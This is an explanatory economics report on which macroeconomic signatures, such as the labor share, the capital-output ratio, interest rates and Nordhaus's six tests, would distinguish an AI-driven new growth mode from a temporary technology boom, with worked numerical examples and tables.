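# Macroeconomic signatures that would distinguish a new growth mode from a technology boom

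## What a new growth mode and a technology boom each predict

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, a period that included the arrival of electric light, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet. Economists disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will change that rate. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (January 2026) describes two possibilities. AI may simply be the latest of the widely useful technologies that have kept the economy changing for a hundred years, or it may differ from them because automating intelligence could have broader effects.

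If AI is one more such technology, it will bring a technology boom, in which growth speeds up for a while and then slows again, leaving output at a higher level. If AI is different, it could start a new growth mode, in which a lasting change in what limits output makes the economy grow many times faster than before.

The economist Anton Korinek, in slides on the Bank of England's website, divides economic history by its scarce input. Before industry, land was scarce because farmland mostly could not expand as populations grew. In the industrial age, which continues today, the supply of workers limits output, even though factories and machines can multiply. In the age of AI that Korinek envisions, machines also do the work of people, so an economy can manufacture labor.

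Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and grows by 2 percent annually. After twenty years it produces 149. If a technology boom raises growth to 3 percent for ten of those years, after which growth returns to 2 percent, output in year twenty is 164. That is about 10 percent above the old path, and output stays that far above it permanently. During the ten years at 3 percent, the economy has elevated growth, meaning growth that is higher than before but not itself rising.

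In another economy, growth accelerates: the rate rises by half a percentage point every year, to 2.5 percent, then 3, then 3.5. This economy produces 403 units in year twenty, but in year three it and the boom economy both produce 109.3 units.

Explosive growth is a looser term for rates far above anything in modern records. The economist William Nordhaus sets the threshold at 20 percent a year, while *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) sets it at 30 percent for the world as a whole. The accelerating economy in the example would take 36 years to reach even Nordhaus's threshold.

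### Growth modes in the past

The case that growth can shift to a different steady rate rests on very long-run history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised until 2000), Robin Hanson took estimates of world output for the past two million years and looked for the smallest number of steady growth rates that would reproduce them. For most of that period, the estimates are really population estimates, since people lived close to subsistence and output moved with population.

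Hanson fitted two models to the series. One adds up several steadily growing economies. The other, which Hanson prefers, also lets an old and a new economy help or displace each other during the changeover.

| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred fit | Yearly growth, preferred fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 0.0003% |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 0.08% |
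| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 11.6% |

Both versions fit the series with average errors under 2 percent. A single curve of ever-accelerating growth has an average error of 10 percent and reaches infinite output in 2004. This is evidence for distinct modes, but both fits have weaknesses. The simple sum needs an extra term with a 58-year doubling time to bridge farming and industry, and Hanson finds it hard to say what that term represents. The preferred fit treats the late twentieth century as the middle of an unfinished transition, with the industrial mode dominant only from 2020. World output in the mid-2020s grows by a little over 3 percent a year, a doubling time of more than twenty years, which matches neither column.

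Extrapolation is even less reliable. In a later IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson reasoned that if the next jump resembled the last two, the world economy would soon double every week to every month. Two jumps are little evidence for a forecast, and Hanson called the data on the forager and early farming eras "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. In the discussion around *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a modeler of the same history conceded that with data this bad, complex mathematics may give no more insight than verbal argument.

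In Hanson's account, most inventions, including ones as large as writing and computers, arrive within a growth mode and do not change its growth rate. A fast-growing industry normally slows down once the rest of the economy limits it. To start a new mode, Hanson argues, an invention would have to relieve a shortage that affects the whole economy, and the obvious candidate is a shortage of human time, since about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. This argument does not depend on exact doubling times.

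### General-purpose technologies

The model for a boom is the general-purpose technology, which spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Steam, electricity and computers are the standard examples. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simpler case, the light bulb. Better light made nearly all indoor work safer and quicker, and productivity grew faster while bulbs spread. Once every workplace had them, the extra growth stopped, but productivity stayed at its new, higher level.

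The electric dynamo did more. It saved energy by replacing the belts that carried power from a central engine to each machine, and it then let factory owners rearrange the whole floor. Each follow-on invention had its own light-bulb effect, and because these effects overlapped, growth stayed elevated for longer.

Baily and colleagues add the microscope as an example of an invention that makes research cheaper and so produces a sustained increase in growth. They find that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. This makes the two views harder to tell apart, since cheaper research could keep growth elevated for decades while people remained the scarce input. Under the definitions above, that would still not be a new growth mode, however long it lasted, because the limit on output would be the same. Growth figures alone might therefore not distinguish a technology boom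 from a new growth mode for a long time.

History also suggests that a technology boom can fail to show up in aggregate growth. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, cites Jones's observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American growth continued at about 2 percent. Perhaps growth would have slowed without a succession of great inventions. Baily and colleagues similarly argue that generative AI must more than offset the fading effects of earlier information technology to raise trend growth.

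Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, found that steam, electricity and information technology all had large effects on productivity, but only after a lag, which was substantial for steam and electricity. According to the IMF's (2025) account of Crafts's work, steam's gains came only after 1830 because the sectors that used it were at first a small part of the economy and because owners had to move workers into factories. A technology boom would therefore start with a few years of flat productivity figures.

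### The quantities to watch

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces for final use in a year, and growth figures exclude inflation. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that increases in labor and capital don't explain, and economists commonly use it as a stand-in for overall efficiency.

The labor share is the fraction of income that goes to workers as wages and benefits; the rest is the capital share, broadly defined. The capital-output ratio is the value of machines, buildings and software divided by a year's output. An economy with $60 trillion of capital and $20 trillion of GDP has a ratio of three.

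Much of the argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input replaces another when their relative price changes. Suppose wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines. If firms respond with about 5 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is one half, and the labor share rises because relative wages rose more than machines per worker. If they respond with 20 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is about two and the labor share falls. At exactly one, the labor share stays the same. Above one, whichever input grows faster takes a rising share of income, and in a modern economy that input is capital.

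### Kaldor's facts and how full automation would break them

In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor described several regularities of industrial growth. The two most relevant here are that output per person grows at a roughly constant rate in the long run and that labor's share of income stays roughly constant. Textbook lists usually add a steady capital-output ratio and a steady return on capital. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025, published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026), Trammell and Korinek ask what would end these regularities.

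The argument starts from the premise that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is currently no higher than one. If the workforce is fixed, a shortage of workers then limits how much additional machines can produce, so the most profitable technology to develop is labor-augmenting, meaning it has the same effect as adding workers. In rich countries that technology has advanced by about 2 percent a year. If people also save a constant fraction of income, capital grows at the same rate as output, and the shares of income going to capital and labor stay constant.

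Now suppose machines can do everything workers do. Trammell and Korinek write the extreme case as

Y = AK + BL

where Y is output, K the number of machines, L the number of workers, B what a worker produces and A how many new machines a machine can build in a year. Labor's share is BL divided by the total. The workforce stays fixed while machines make more machines, so that share shrinks toward zero. If A is 0.4 and half of all output goes back into building machines, the stock of machines ends up growing by 20 percent a year, before wear and tear. With A constant the economy settles into fast but steady growth. If A also improves, growth keeps accelerating.

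In the same equation, the interest rate must equal the return on capital, A, so it rises as machines improve. The capital-output ratio first climbs toward 1/A as labor's share of output shrinks, then falls as A rises. If A and B are fixed, all growth comes from added capital, so measured total factor productivity would not rise even as output per hour rose rapidly.

Machines need not be perfect substitutes for workers to break both of Kaldor's regularities. An elasticity of substitution above one is enough under almost any standard assumptions. Natural resources could slow growth, so a new growth mode need not accelerate forever. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if natural resources receive 5 percent of income, automation would raise capital's share from 33 to 95 percent and long-run growth more than tenfold, but to a steady rate instead of an ever-rising one.

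The labor share would also be a misleading indicator in some scenarios. If machines could build machines without help but people remained necessary for consumer goods and services, growth could be rapid while the labor share stayed constant, but only if the elasticity in the consumer sector were exactly one. If AI automated research and development but not production, the labor share would probably stay above zero, and the effect on growth could be anything from moderate to explosive. Wages are a poor guide in every scenario. Trammell and Korinek show that they may rise or fall under full automation.

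A different objection is that full automation is the wrong case to study. In bottleneck models, such as the one in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the tasks that machines still cannot do limit the gains from automating the others for a long time. These models have the same end state but take longer to reach it, which makes the early years look even more like a boom.

### What a test requires

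A signature is an observable aggregate that would behave differently in a new growth mode than in a technology boom, and it can distinguish the two only if their predictions differ at the time it is measured. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose a surge in data-center spending has a 90 percent chance of occurring if a new growth mode is starting and an 80 percent chance in a boom. Seeing the surge multiplies the odds of a new mode by 90/80, or about 1.1. If a ten-point fall in the labor share within five years has a 50 percent chance in a new mode and a 2 percent chance in a boom, seeing it multiplies the odds by 25. A dramatic number can therefore be weak evidence, because it may be almost as likely in a boom. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab keeps a monthly set of indicators descended from six tests that Nordhaus proposed. Its paper *Tracking the economic singularity* says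 that these indicators are consistent with a takeoff but do not prove that one is coming.

Ordinary-looking data would not distinguish a new growth mode from a technology boom either. In the modest scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030, which ordinary fluctuations could hide. Trammell and Korinek point out that if a takeoff began with automated research, theory predicts very little warning in conventional statistics. Interest rates might be an exception, since they can move on expectations. People who foresee much higher incomes have less reason to save now, so lenders demand a higher return.

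The effective cost of AI labor is what it costs to have AI finish a task to an acceptable standard, including failed attempts and human checking. Information capital means computers, chips, software and related equipment. In the signatures below, "early" means the years when AI does some tasks well but people still limit output. "Late" means after the boom has ended or, under the new growth mode view, once machines can do nearly all production and research.

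| Signature | Boom, early | Boom, late | New growth mode, early | New growth mode, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per person | Near 2%, or somewhat elevated | Back near 2%, from a higher level | Much the same as a boom, then accelerating | Many times 2%, steady or still rising |
| Labor productivity growth | Flat at first, then elevated | Back to trend | Flat or elevated, then accelerating | Very high, as hours worked cease to limit output |
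| Labor share | Roughly steady, with ordinary drift | Roughly steady | Small decline, hard to tell from drift | Falls toward zero, unless people stay essential in consumer goods and services |
| Effective cost of AI labor | Below wages on some tasks | Below wages on a limited range of tasks | Below wages on a widening range | Below wages on nearly all tasks, physical ones included |
| Capital-output ratio | Rises during the build-out | Settles down | Rises during the build-out | Falls, as each machine produces more |
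| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises | Levels off | Rises | Keeps rising |
| Real interest rates | Little change or a modest rise | Back near earlier levels | May rise ahead of growth | Very high, in line with the return on capital |
| AI's share of research effort | Rises | Levels off, with people still the limit | Rises | Close to all of it |

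## Nordhaus's growth model and his six tests

William Nordhaus made the first formal attempt to test with economic statistics whether a new growth mode is approaching. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he built a growth model, worked out what a takeoff in that model would look like in American data, and checked the data. He revised the paper under the same title in 2017 and published it in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021. He calls the change a "singularity" and dates it to the year growth passes 20 percent. All three versions conclude that it is not near.

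Nordhaus asks why overall economic growth was unremarkable between 1940 and 2014 even though the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year. His answer is that people consume more than information, and making almost anything also takes labor, energy and materials. The effect of cheaper computation on growth therefore depends on how readily information can replace these other goods and inputs.

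### The model

Output in the model comes from two inputs, labor and information capital:

Y = F(AK, L)

Here K is the quantity of information capital, L is labor together with every other input, and A measures how productive each unit of capital is. All technical progress raises A, which has the same effect as adding capital, so economists call it capital-augmenting. People save and invest a fixed fraction s of output, while a fraction δ of the existing capital wears out each year. The capital stock therefore grows at the rate sY/K − δ.

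The growth rate of output is a weighted average of the growth rates of the two inputs:

g(Y) = α[g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α)g(L)

The weight α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital, AK, rises by 1 percent. In a competitive economy it equals capital's share of income. Effective capital grows much faster than the workforce, and the elasticity of substitution determines how α changes as a result.

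With an elasticity below one, α shrinks toward zero. Computers keep improving, but workers are the bottleneck, so output ends up growing only as fast as the workforce and income per person stops rising.

With an elasticity of exactly one, α never changes. Output and capital settle to a common growth rate of n + hα/(1 − α), where n is the growth rate of the workforce and h is the rate at which A improves. If A improves by 10 percent a year while capital earns a third of income and the workforce is constant, the economy grows by 5 percent a year forever.

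With an elasticity above one, α rises toward one. Labor's contribution becomes negligible and output becomes proportional to effective capital, so Y = cAK for some constant c. Each unit of capital then produces cA units of output a year, and the growth equation becomes

g(Y) = h + scA − δ

Both h and δ are constants, but A grows exponentially, so the growth rate rises without limit. Suppose people save 20 percent of output, A improves by 10 percent a year, and a unit of capital currently produces half a unit of output. Ignoring wear and tear, the economy grows by 20 percent: 10 points from better machines and 10 from additional ones. Seven years later each machine produces twice as much, so the same saving rate expands the stock of machines by 20 percent a year instead of 10, and growth is 30 percent. After another seven years it is 50 percent. The pace of innovation stays constant throughout.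 Growth accelerates because the economy itself produces information capital.

Growth in this model is finite in any year, however high it eventually goes. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) criticizes Nordhaus for not distinguishing this takeoff from one in which output becomes infinite at a particular date. The distinction matters little for his tests, since growth passes 20 percent in both cases.

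The result surprised Nordhaus, so he ran a simulation to check whether it was a mistake or would only matter millennia from now. He held the workforce constant, let A improve by 10 percent a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth rises beyond the range of his chart after about 70 years. If effective capital grows more slowly, this happens much later.

Wages also take off, growing by 200 percent a year by year 80 of the simulation, although workers receive almost none of total income. At an elasticity of 1.25, workers and machines still complement each other slightly, so a vast increase in machines makes each worker more valuable. With a constant workforce, the algebra implies that wages grow at four-fifths the rate of output. Trammell and Korinek point out that wages in this kind of model stagnate only if machines are perfect substitutes for people.

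Averages could hide large differences between workers. In a variant of Nordhaus's model with two kinds of worker, information capital is a perfect substitute for unskilled workers and an imperfect substitute for skilled ones. Skilled wages rise sharply, while unskilled wages fall in line with the price of machines. Nordhaus cites as a precedent the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who could add several columns of figures at once and earned a premium until mechanical calculators arrived.

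### Why consumer demand cannot produce a takeoff

Growth can also change because people change what they buy. The economist William Baumol described a "cost disease" in which spending shifts toward activities whose productivity barely improves, such as live performance, which slows overall growth. Nordhaus considers the opposite case, which he calls growth euphoria. An economy makes two goods, information and handicrafts. Information gets cheaper by 10 percent a year and handicrafts do not. If the elasticity of substitution in demand is above one, people spend a growing share of their money on information, and growth in total consumption rises.

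Growth rises toward 10 percent and stays there. In this version, people consume cheap information but it does not help produce more information, so growth does not exceed that of the fastest-growing sector. The rise is also slow. Computers and similar equipment made up about 2 percent of consumption in 2000. With an elasticity of 1.25, their share reaches 2.6 percent after ten years, which is close to what happened, and annual consumption growth increases by 0.06 percentage points.

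The 2015 version treated consumer demand as a possible route to the Singularity. In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus says only substitution in production can lead there. The evidence is against the demand route in any case. Nordhaus compared price changes with spending changes in up to 90 categories of American consumption. Between 1929 and 2012, a 10 percent fall in a category's relative price went with a fall of about 4 percent in its share of spending. The relationship reversed after 1990, but too weakly to distinguish from chance. On net, these shifts in spending have slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

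### The six tests

A takeoff in the model would leave several traces, and Nordhaus looked for each of them in American data.

| Test | Data | Verdict | Projected date of 20 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above one | 1948–2014 | Ambiguous | None |
| Productivity growth rising | 1890–2014 | Negative | None |
| Capital's share of income rising | 1948–2015 | Positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
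| Capital-output ratio rising ever faster | 1960–2012 | Negative | None |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | 1960–2012 | Positive | More than 100 years away |
| Hidden productivity growth showing up outside information technology | 1987–2014 | Negative | None |

**Substitution.** The model depends on the elasticity of substitution, and nobody has established its value. The studies that Nordhaus reviews range from 0.7 for American manufacturing to about 1.25. His own estimate for American nonfarm business is 1.08 if technology has favored neither capital nor labor, and 0.66 if he allows for a steady bias toward one of them. In the model, growth would eventually accelerate at 1.08, but the economy would stagnate at 0.66. He also estimated the elasticity between information-processing equipment and other kinds of capital, which was about 1.6 over the whole period from 1929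 to 2015 but only about 0.7 after 2000.

**Productivity growth.** Total factor productivity growth rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and then fell, averaging 1.0 percent a year between 2000 and 2014. Productivity growth is the most direct test, but Nordhaus does not think it identifies a takeoff well, since it could rise for many other reasons.

**Capital's share.** Capital's share of income rose by about 0.2 percentage points a year after 1990 and by nearly 0.5 points a year after 2000. Nordhaus counted this as qualified support for a takeoff. His measure of capital income included everything except labor compensation, even housing income and some earnings of the self-employed, so the true rise was probably smaller. He also knew of no good explanation for the rise, so he could not link it to better computers.

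**The capital-output ratio.** The ratio for all private capital fell by 0.5 percent a year from 1960 to 1990, by 1.2 percent a year in the 1990s and by 0.2 percent a year from 2000 to 2012. Information-processing equipment grew faster than output, but it was too small a share of total capital to raise the overall ratio. These figures are evidence against an approaching takeoff if the ratio should rise before one, but other economists dispute that it should.

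**Information capital's share.** Information-processing equipment rose from 1.8 percent of private capital in 1960 to 4.5 percent in 1990, then fell to 3.7 percent in 2012. Intellectual property, which includes software and research, rose throughout, from 2.8 to 6.4 percent. Together they made up about a tenth of the capital stock in 2012.

**Mismeasurement.** Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, had argued that a productivity explosion was already under way in Silicon Valley and that statisticians could not see it. Nordhaus devised a way to check this. If official figures badly understate how fast computers are improving, the hidden progress should appear as productivity growth in the industries that use computers. An airline that buys them, for example, would increase its output while its measured inputs hardly changed, and the difference would appear as a jump in its total factor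 productivity.

Among the industries examined, computers and electronics had the fastest productivity growth, at 7.6 percent a year between 1987 and 2014. Air transportation was second, at 2.7 percent. Productivity growth sped up after 2000 in some industries and slowed in others, without any pattern. In computers and electronics, it fell from 11.0 percent a year before 2000 to 4.5 percent afterward.

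The check cannot detect progress that goes straight to consumers, such as better phone cameras. Nordhaus relies on a separate calculation for that, but it contains an error. Consumers' purchases of information technology are about 2.5 percent of GDP. He calculates that if official figures missed 10 points a year of productivity growth in these products, which he regards as an upper bound, they would understate aggregate productivity growth by 0.025 points. However, 2.5 percent of 10 points is 0.25 points, ten times his figure. The error appears in both the 2015 and 2017 versions. A quarter of a point is a sizable addition to productivity growth of 1 percent, but far too small to be a takeoff.

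### What changed between versions

The 2017 revision replaced two of Nordhaus's six tests from 2015 with the ones on substitution and mismeasurement. In the two earlier tests, Nordhaus looked for a faster fall in the price of capital goods and for faster wage growth, and found neither. The price of capital relative to wages fell by 1.4 percent a year between 1960 and 1990 but by only 0.5 percent a year between 2000 and 2012. Growth in real hourly pay slowed from 1.8 percent a year to 1.1 percent over roughly the same periods.

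The 2017 results seem largely unchanged in the 2021 article. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which uses three of the tests in its own scoreboard, lists the same six for the published article. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports the same main result, that growth of 20 percent is at least 100 years away. The 2021 article's introduction, reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), is a little more cautious. It calls the conclusion "tentative" and presents the tests as a source of early warnings.

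There is also little sign of newer data on capital. In Nordhaus's *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the spreadsheet of capital stocks dates from June 2014 and the simulation from October 2016. Only the two productivity spreadsheets are from 2019. Nordhaus's 2021 article therefore probably relies on capital stock figures that end in 2012, a decade before ChatGPT was released.

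### How much the dates are worth

In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent at about the time that capital's share of income passes 80 percent. Nordhaus therefore projects when the actual share will reach 80 percent. If it rises 0.47 percentage points a year from roughly 40 percent, it will do so in about 2100. He calls this kind of projection "primitive", and the result depends heavily on the starting year. At the slower pace measured since 1990, the same increase would take two centuries.

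One objection is that Nordhaus extrapolates trends linearly, although his model predicts that they will curve. To check how much this matters, one can run the model with capital initially receiving a third of income, capital and output both initially growing by 5 percent a year, and 5 percent of capital wearing out annually. With Nordhaus's other settings, growth passes 20 percent in about year 48, and capital's share of income reaches 80 percent in about year 53.

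An economist in year 20 who extends the previous ten years' trend in capital's share in a straight line would expect the share to reach 80 percent in about year 60, only seven years late. The same method applied to the growth rate would put 20 percent growth in about year 86, nearly forty years late. Straight-line projection therefore works tolerably well for capital's share, even on the way to a takeoff, but very badly for growth.

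The elasticity matters far more. Lowering it from 1.25 to 1.1 in the same exercise delays 20 percent growth from about year 48 to about year 92. If the elasticity is below one, growth never reaches 20 percent. Nordhaus's estimates fall on both sides of one, so the model is compatible with a takeoff this century, a takeoff much later, or none.

The data also match the model's variables only loosely. The equations refer to information capital, but the third test uses a measure of capital that includes houses, factories and office buildings. If information capital is only a tenth of the total, its share of income must start well below 40 percent and rise much further to reach the 80 percent threshold. For the fifth test, Nordhaus applies that same threshold to information capital's share of the capital stock, although it was set for capital's share of income. These mismatches make the projected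 dates unreliable, but not all of them make the dates too late.

### Would the tests give any warning?

Robin Hanson responded to the 2015 version in a post titled *Failed Singularity Model*. He noted that four of the six predictions had the wrong sign and that the best estimates of the elasticity were below one. He did not conclude that a takeoff was impossible, since this was only one of many possible models. The model was concrete enough to fail such tests, and he challenged others to produce a simple one that fit the data better.

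Commenters in a GreaterWrong forum thread with the same title as the paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, thought the exercise missed the point. One argued that if machine intelligence begins to improve itself only after crossing some threshold, past economic data could not contain any sign of it. Another did not expect trends outside AI to be informative.

Trammell and Korinek describe a standard growth model in which this objection holds. Firms can put their capital into ordinary equipment or into robots that do a worker's job. At first robots cost too much to be worth building, and the economy has steady growth, a constant labor share and an elasticity of one. As capital accumulates, wages rise until a robot is worth its price. If capital earns a third of income, that happens when a robot costs less than twice the existing capital per worker, or $600,000 in an economy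 with $300,000 of capital per worker. From then on, robots and workers are interchangeable at the margin, growth accelerates and labor's share falls toward zero.

Nordhaus's tests of substitution, productivity growth, capital's share and the capital-output ratio would all show nothing unusual the year before firms built the first robot. Their results would start to change afterward, so they could confirm a takeoff but not predict it. Rising wages are enough to make firms start building robots, even if robots never improve. Because the elasticity of substitution can jump, an estimate from past data may be a poor guide to the future.

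Nordhaus illustrates the same logic with airplane pilots. Cutting a crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, and cutting it from one to none makes output per pilot infinite. A statistician who had only seen the first kind of change would have no basis for predicting the second.

How serious this is depends on how similar jobs are. The robot model has a single threshold because it has only one kind of work. In a real economy, some tasks become worth automating decades before others, and automating each one should raise capital's share slightly. The more spread out this process is, the more warning the tests would give. Nordhaus's confidence that a takeoff would "flash warning signals" depends on this kind of gradual approach, which he builds into his simulation by setting the elasticity above one from the first year.

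The two positive results would also be unsurprising in a technology boom, so they did little to favor one view over the other in 2017. The negative results were more informative because they showed that no broad acceleration had begun by about 2014. But they cover the period before modern AI, so they provide little evidence about a change that might start later.

Nordhaus agrees in theory with a line of work, including Hanson's, in which machines that can replace workers make explosive growth highly plausible. He derives unbounded growth from easy substitution and thinks that physical limits need not prevent it, noting that the energy needed for a calculation has fallen about ten-trillion-fold since the ENIAC computer of the 1940s. He doubted, on empirical grounds, whether machines were replacing people readily enough for such growth to have begun. His work is sometimes taken as an argument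 against the theory itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, for example, contrasts it with the line of work that includes Hanson's.

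## Accelerating growth versus a temporarily higher rate

The growth rate is the most direct signature, and Nordhaus found no acceleration in productivity data through 2014. More recent figures need careful reading because a technology boom can easily produce faster growth in its first few years than a new growth mode does.

Suppose two economies both start with an output of 100. In the first, a boom raises growth from 2 percent a year to 3.5 percent for ten years, then growth returns to 2 percent. The second is the accelerating economy described earlier, where growth starts at 2.5 percent and rises by half a percentage point every year.

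| Year | Boom: growth | Boom: output | Accelerating path: growth | Accelerating path: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 103.5 | 2.5% | 102.5 |
| 3 | 3.5% | 110.9 | 3.5% | 109.3 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 118.8 | 4.5% | 118.8 |
| 10 | 3.5% | 141.1 | 7.0% | 158.9 |
| 15 | 2.0% | 155.7 | 9.5% | 238.9 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 172.0 | 12.0% | 402.5 |

After three years, output is up 10.9 percent in the boom economy and 9.3 percent in the accelerating one. The two are level after five years. After ten, the boom economy has grown by 41 percent and the accelerating one by 59 percent. Both grow at 3.5 percent in year three, so an economist who saw only that year's growth rates could not tell them apart.

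The year-to-year change in the growth rate helps distinguish the two cases. In the boom economy that change is zero from the second year until the boom ends, and on the accelerating path it is always half a percentage point. Real booms build more gradually, because a technology takes time to spread. If this one had built up over three years, with growth of 2.5, 3 and 3.5 percent, it would match the accelerating path exactly until year four. A few years of rising growth are therefore compatible with a boom, but a boom's growth rate cannot keep rising once most of the economy has adopted the technology.

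### The American boom of 1995 to 2004

The best-documented modern case of elevated growth is the rise in U.S. productivity brought by computers and the internet. Output per hour in U.S. businesses outside farming grew by about 1.5 percent a year between 1973 and 1995, about 3 percent a year between 1995 and 2004, and about 1.5 percent a year over the next 15 years. Nine years at the higher rate left output per hour about 14 percent above the old trend.

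In *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (2008), Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh broke the speed-up down by source. On their somewhat broader measure, labor productivity growth rose from 1.5 percent a year before 1995 to 2.7 percent between 1995 and 2000. About half of the increase came from more capital per hour worked, mostly computers and software, and the other half from total factor productivity, at first largely in the industries that made computers and chips.

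Investment in information technology slumped after the 2000 dot-com crash, but productivity still grew by about 2.5 percent a year between 2000 and 2006, with more of the gains coming from industries outside information technology. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh expected productivity to grow by about 2.4 percent a year for another decade, but growth turned out to be much slower. John Fernald later showed that the slowdown began before the 2008 financial crisis and was concentrated in industries that made information technology or used it heavily. One would expect this pattern if the technology had already delivered most of its gains.

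Productivity growth in this episode rose once, stayed roughly level and then fell back. GDP grew more than 4 percent in every year from 1997 to 2000, so a boom can produce a few years of growth at that pace.

### The productivity J-curve

A boom can also be under way before it appears in the data. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this problem in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To benefit from a general-purpose technology, firms have to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and organize their data. This work is an investment, since it costs money now and pays off later, but national accounts omit most of it because firms do it for their own use.

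Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of output a year. For two years, five of them stop production work to redesign the firm's work around a new technology. Measured output falls to 95 while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops 5 percent, even though the five are producing valuable know-how. In the third year they return to their old jobs, and the redesign makes everyone 10 percent more productive than before. Output rises to 110, and measured productivity rises 16 percent in a single year.

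Measured productivity dips and then climbs in a J shape. The measure misses real investment that firms make during the dip, and it overstates the gain during the climb. If many firms went through this at different times, measured growth would fall and then rise for several years. That would look much like the start of accelerating growth until firms finished reorganizing and the rise stopped.

Unmeasured investment can be large. After adjusting for the kind that accompanies computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American total factor productivity in 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official level. But a technology that never pays off would produce the same dip, so the J-curve does not make disappointing figures a good sign.

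### Weak links

A new growth mode could also start slowly. In Jones and Tonetti's model, output depends on many different tasks, all of them necessary. A machine can fully replace a person at any one task once it is good enough, but one task is a poor substitute for another (the model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3). The tasks that are not automated, which Jones and Tonetti call "weak links", therefore limit total output however cheap the automated ones become. Jones gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

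Firms in the model automate a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker. They gain nothing at that moment, because the costs are equal. The gain comes later, since the machine keeps improving at the task and people hardly do:

Total factor productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline covers people's own improvement at a given task and all other sources of efficiency. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, Jones and Tonetti estimate a baseline of −0.1 percent a year at most. Capital's share averaged 35 percent, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Together these figures imply total factor productivity growth of about 1.2 percent a year, which matches the actual rate.

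Jones and Tonetti also calculated that if firms had kept buying better machines but had automated no additional tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared. In this account, growth came mostly from using fast-improving machines for more and more tasks. Automation has therefore been raising productivity for decades without accelerating growth.

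The measurement of automation is the weakest part of the exercise. No official statistics record what fraction of tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti had a ChatGPT research tool list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. Its answers imply that machines did a third of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, and that firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". If the true automation rate is half as high, their minimum estimate of machines' lead over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

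The low elasticity has better support. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of published estimates whose preferred elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.3, and newer studies that find between 0.4 and 0.7. In their model, these figures are upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to prices by automating. One of Nordhaus's two estimates for capital and labor is near the top of that range, and the other is above it.

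Computers' share of private business income is further evidence. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. Prices fell faster than quantities rose, as one would expect with an elasticity below one.

### How much weak links slow growth

Weak links limit the gains from even extreme automation. Suppose machines take over tasks that account for a share s of income and then perform them in unlimited quantities. If σ is the elasticity between tasks, output is multiplied by

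(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, so at an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, unlimited software would raise output by less than 1 percent. Jones and Tonetti take all cognitive work to be a third of GDP, and at the same elasticity, an unlimited amount of it would raise output by less than 20 percent. At an elasticity of 0.75, however, unlimited cognitive work would more than triple output.

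This calculation also assumes that the displaced workers stay idle. If all of them moved into the remaining tasks, the gain from automating cognitive work at an elasticity of 0.3 could be as high as 78 percent. Retraining that many people would take years, so the smaller figure may describe the short run better than the long run.

To study growth over time, Jones and Tonetti let machines take over research tasks as well, so that automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. They simulate two futures, one in which machines keep improving as they have in American business as a whole, and one in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

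| | Machines improve as in business overall | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | About 2.5% after several decades | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person by 2060 | 13% higher than with constant growth | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

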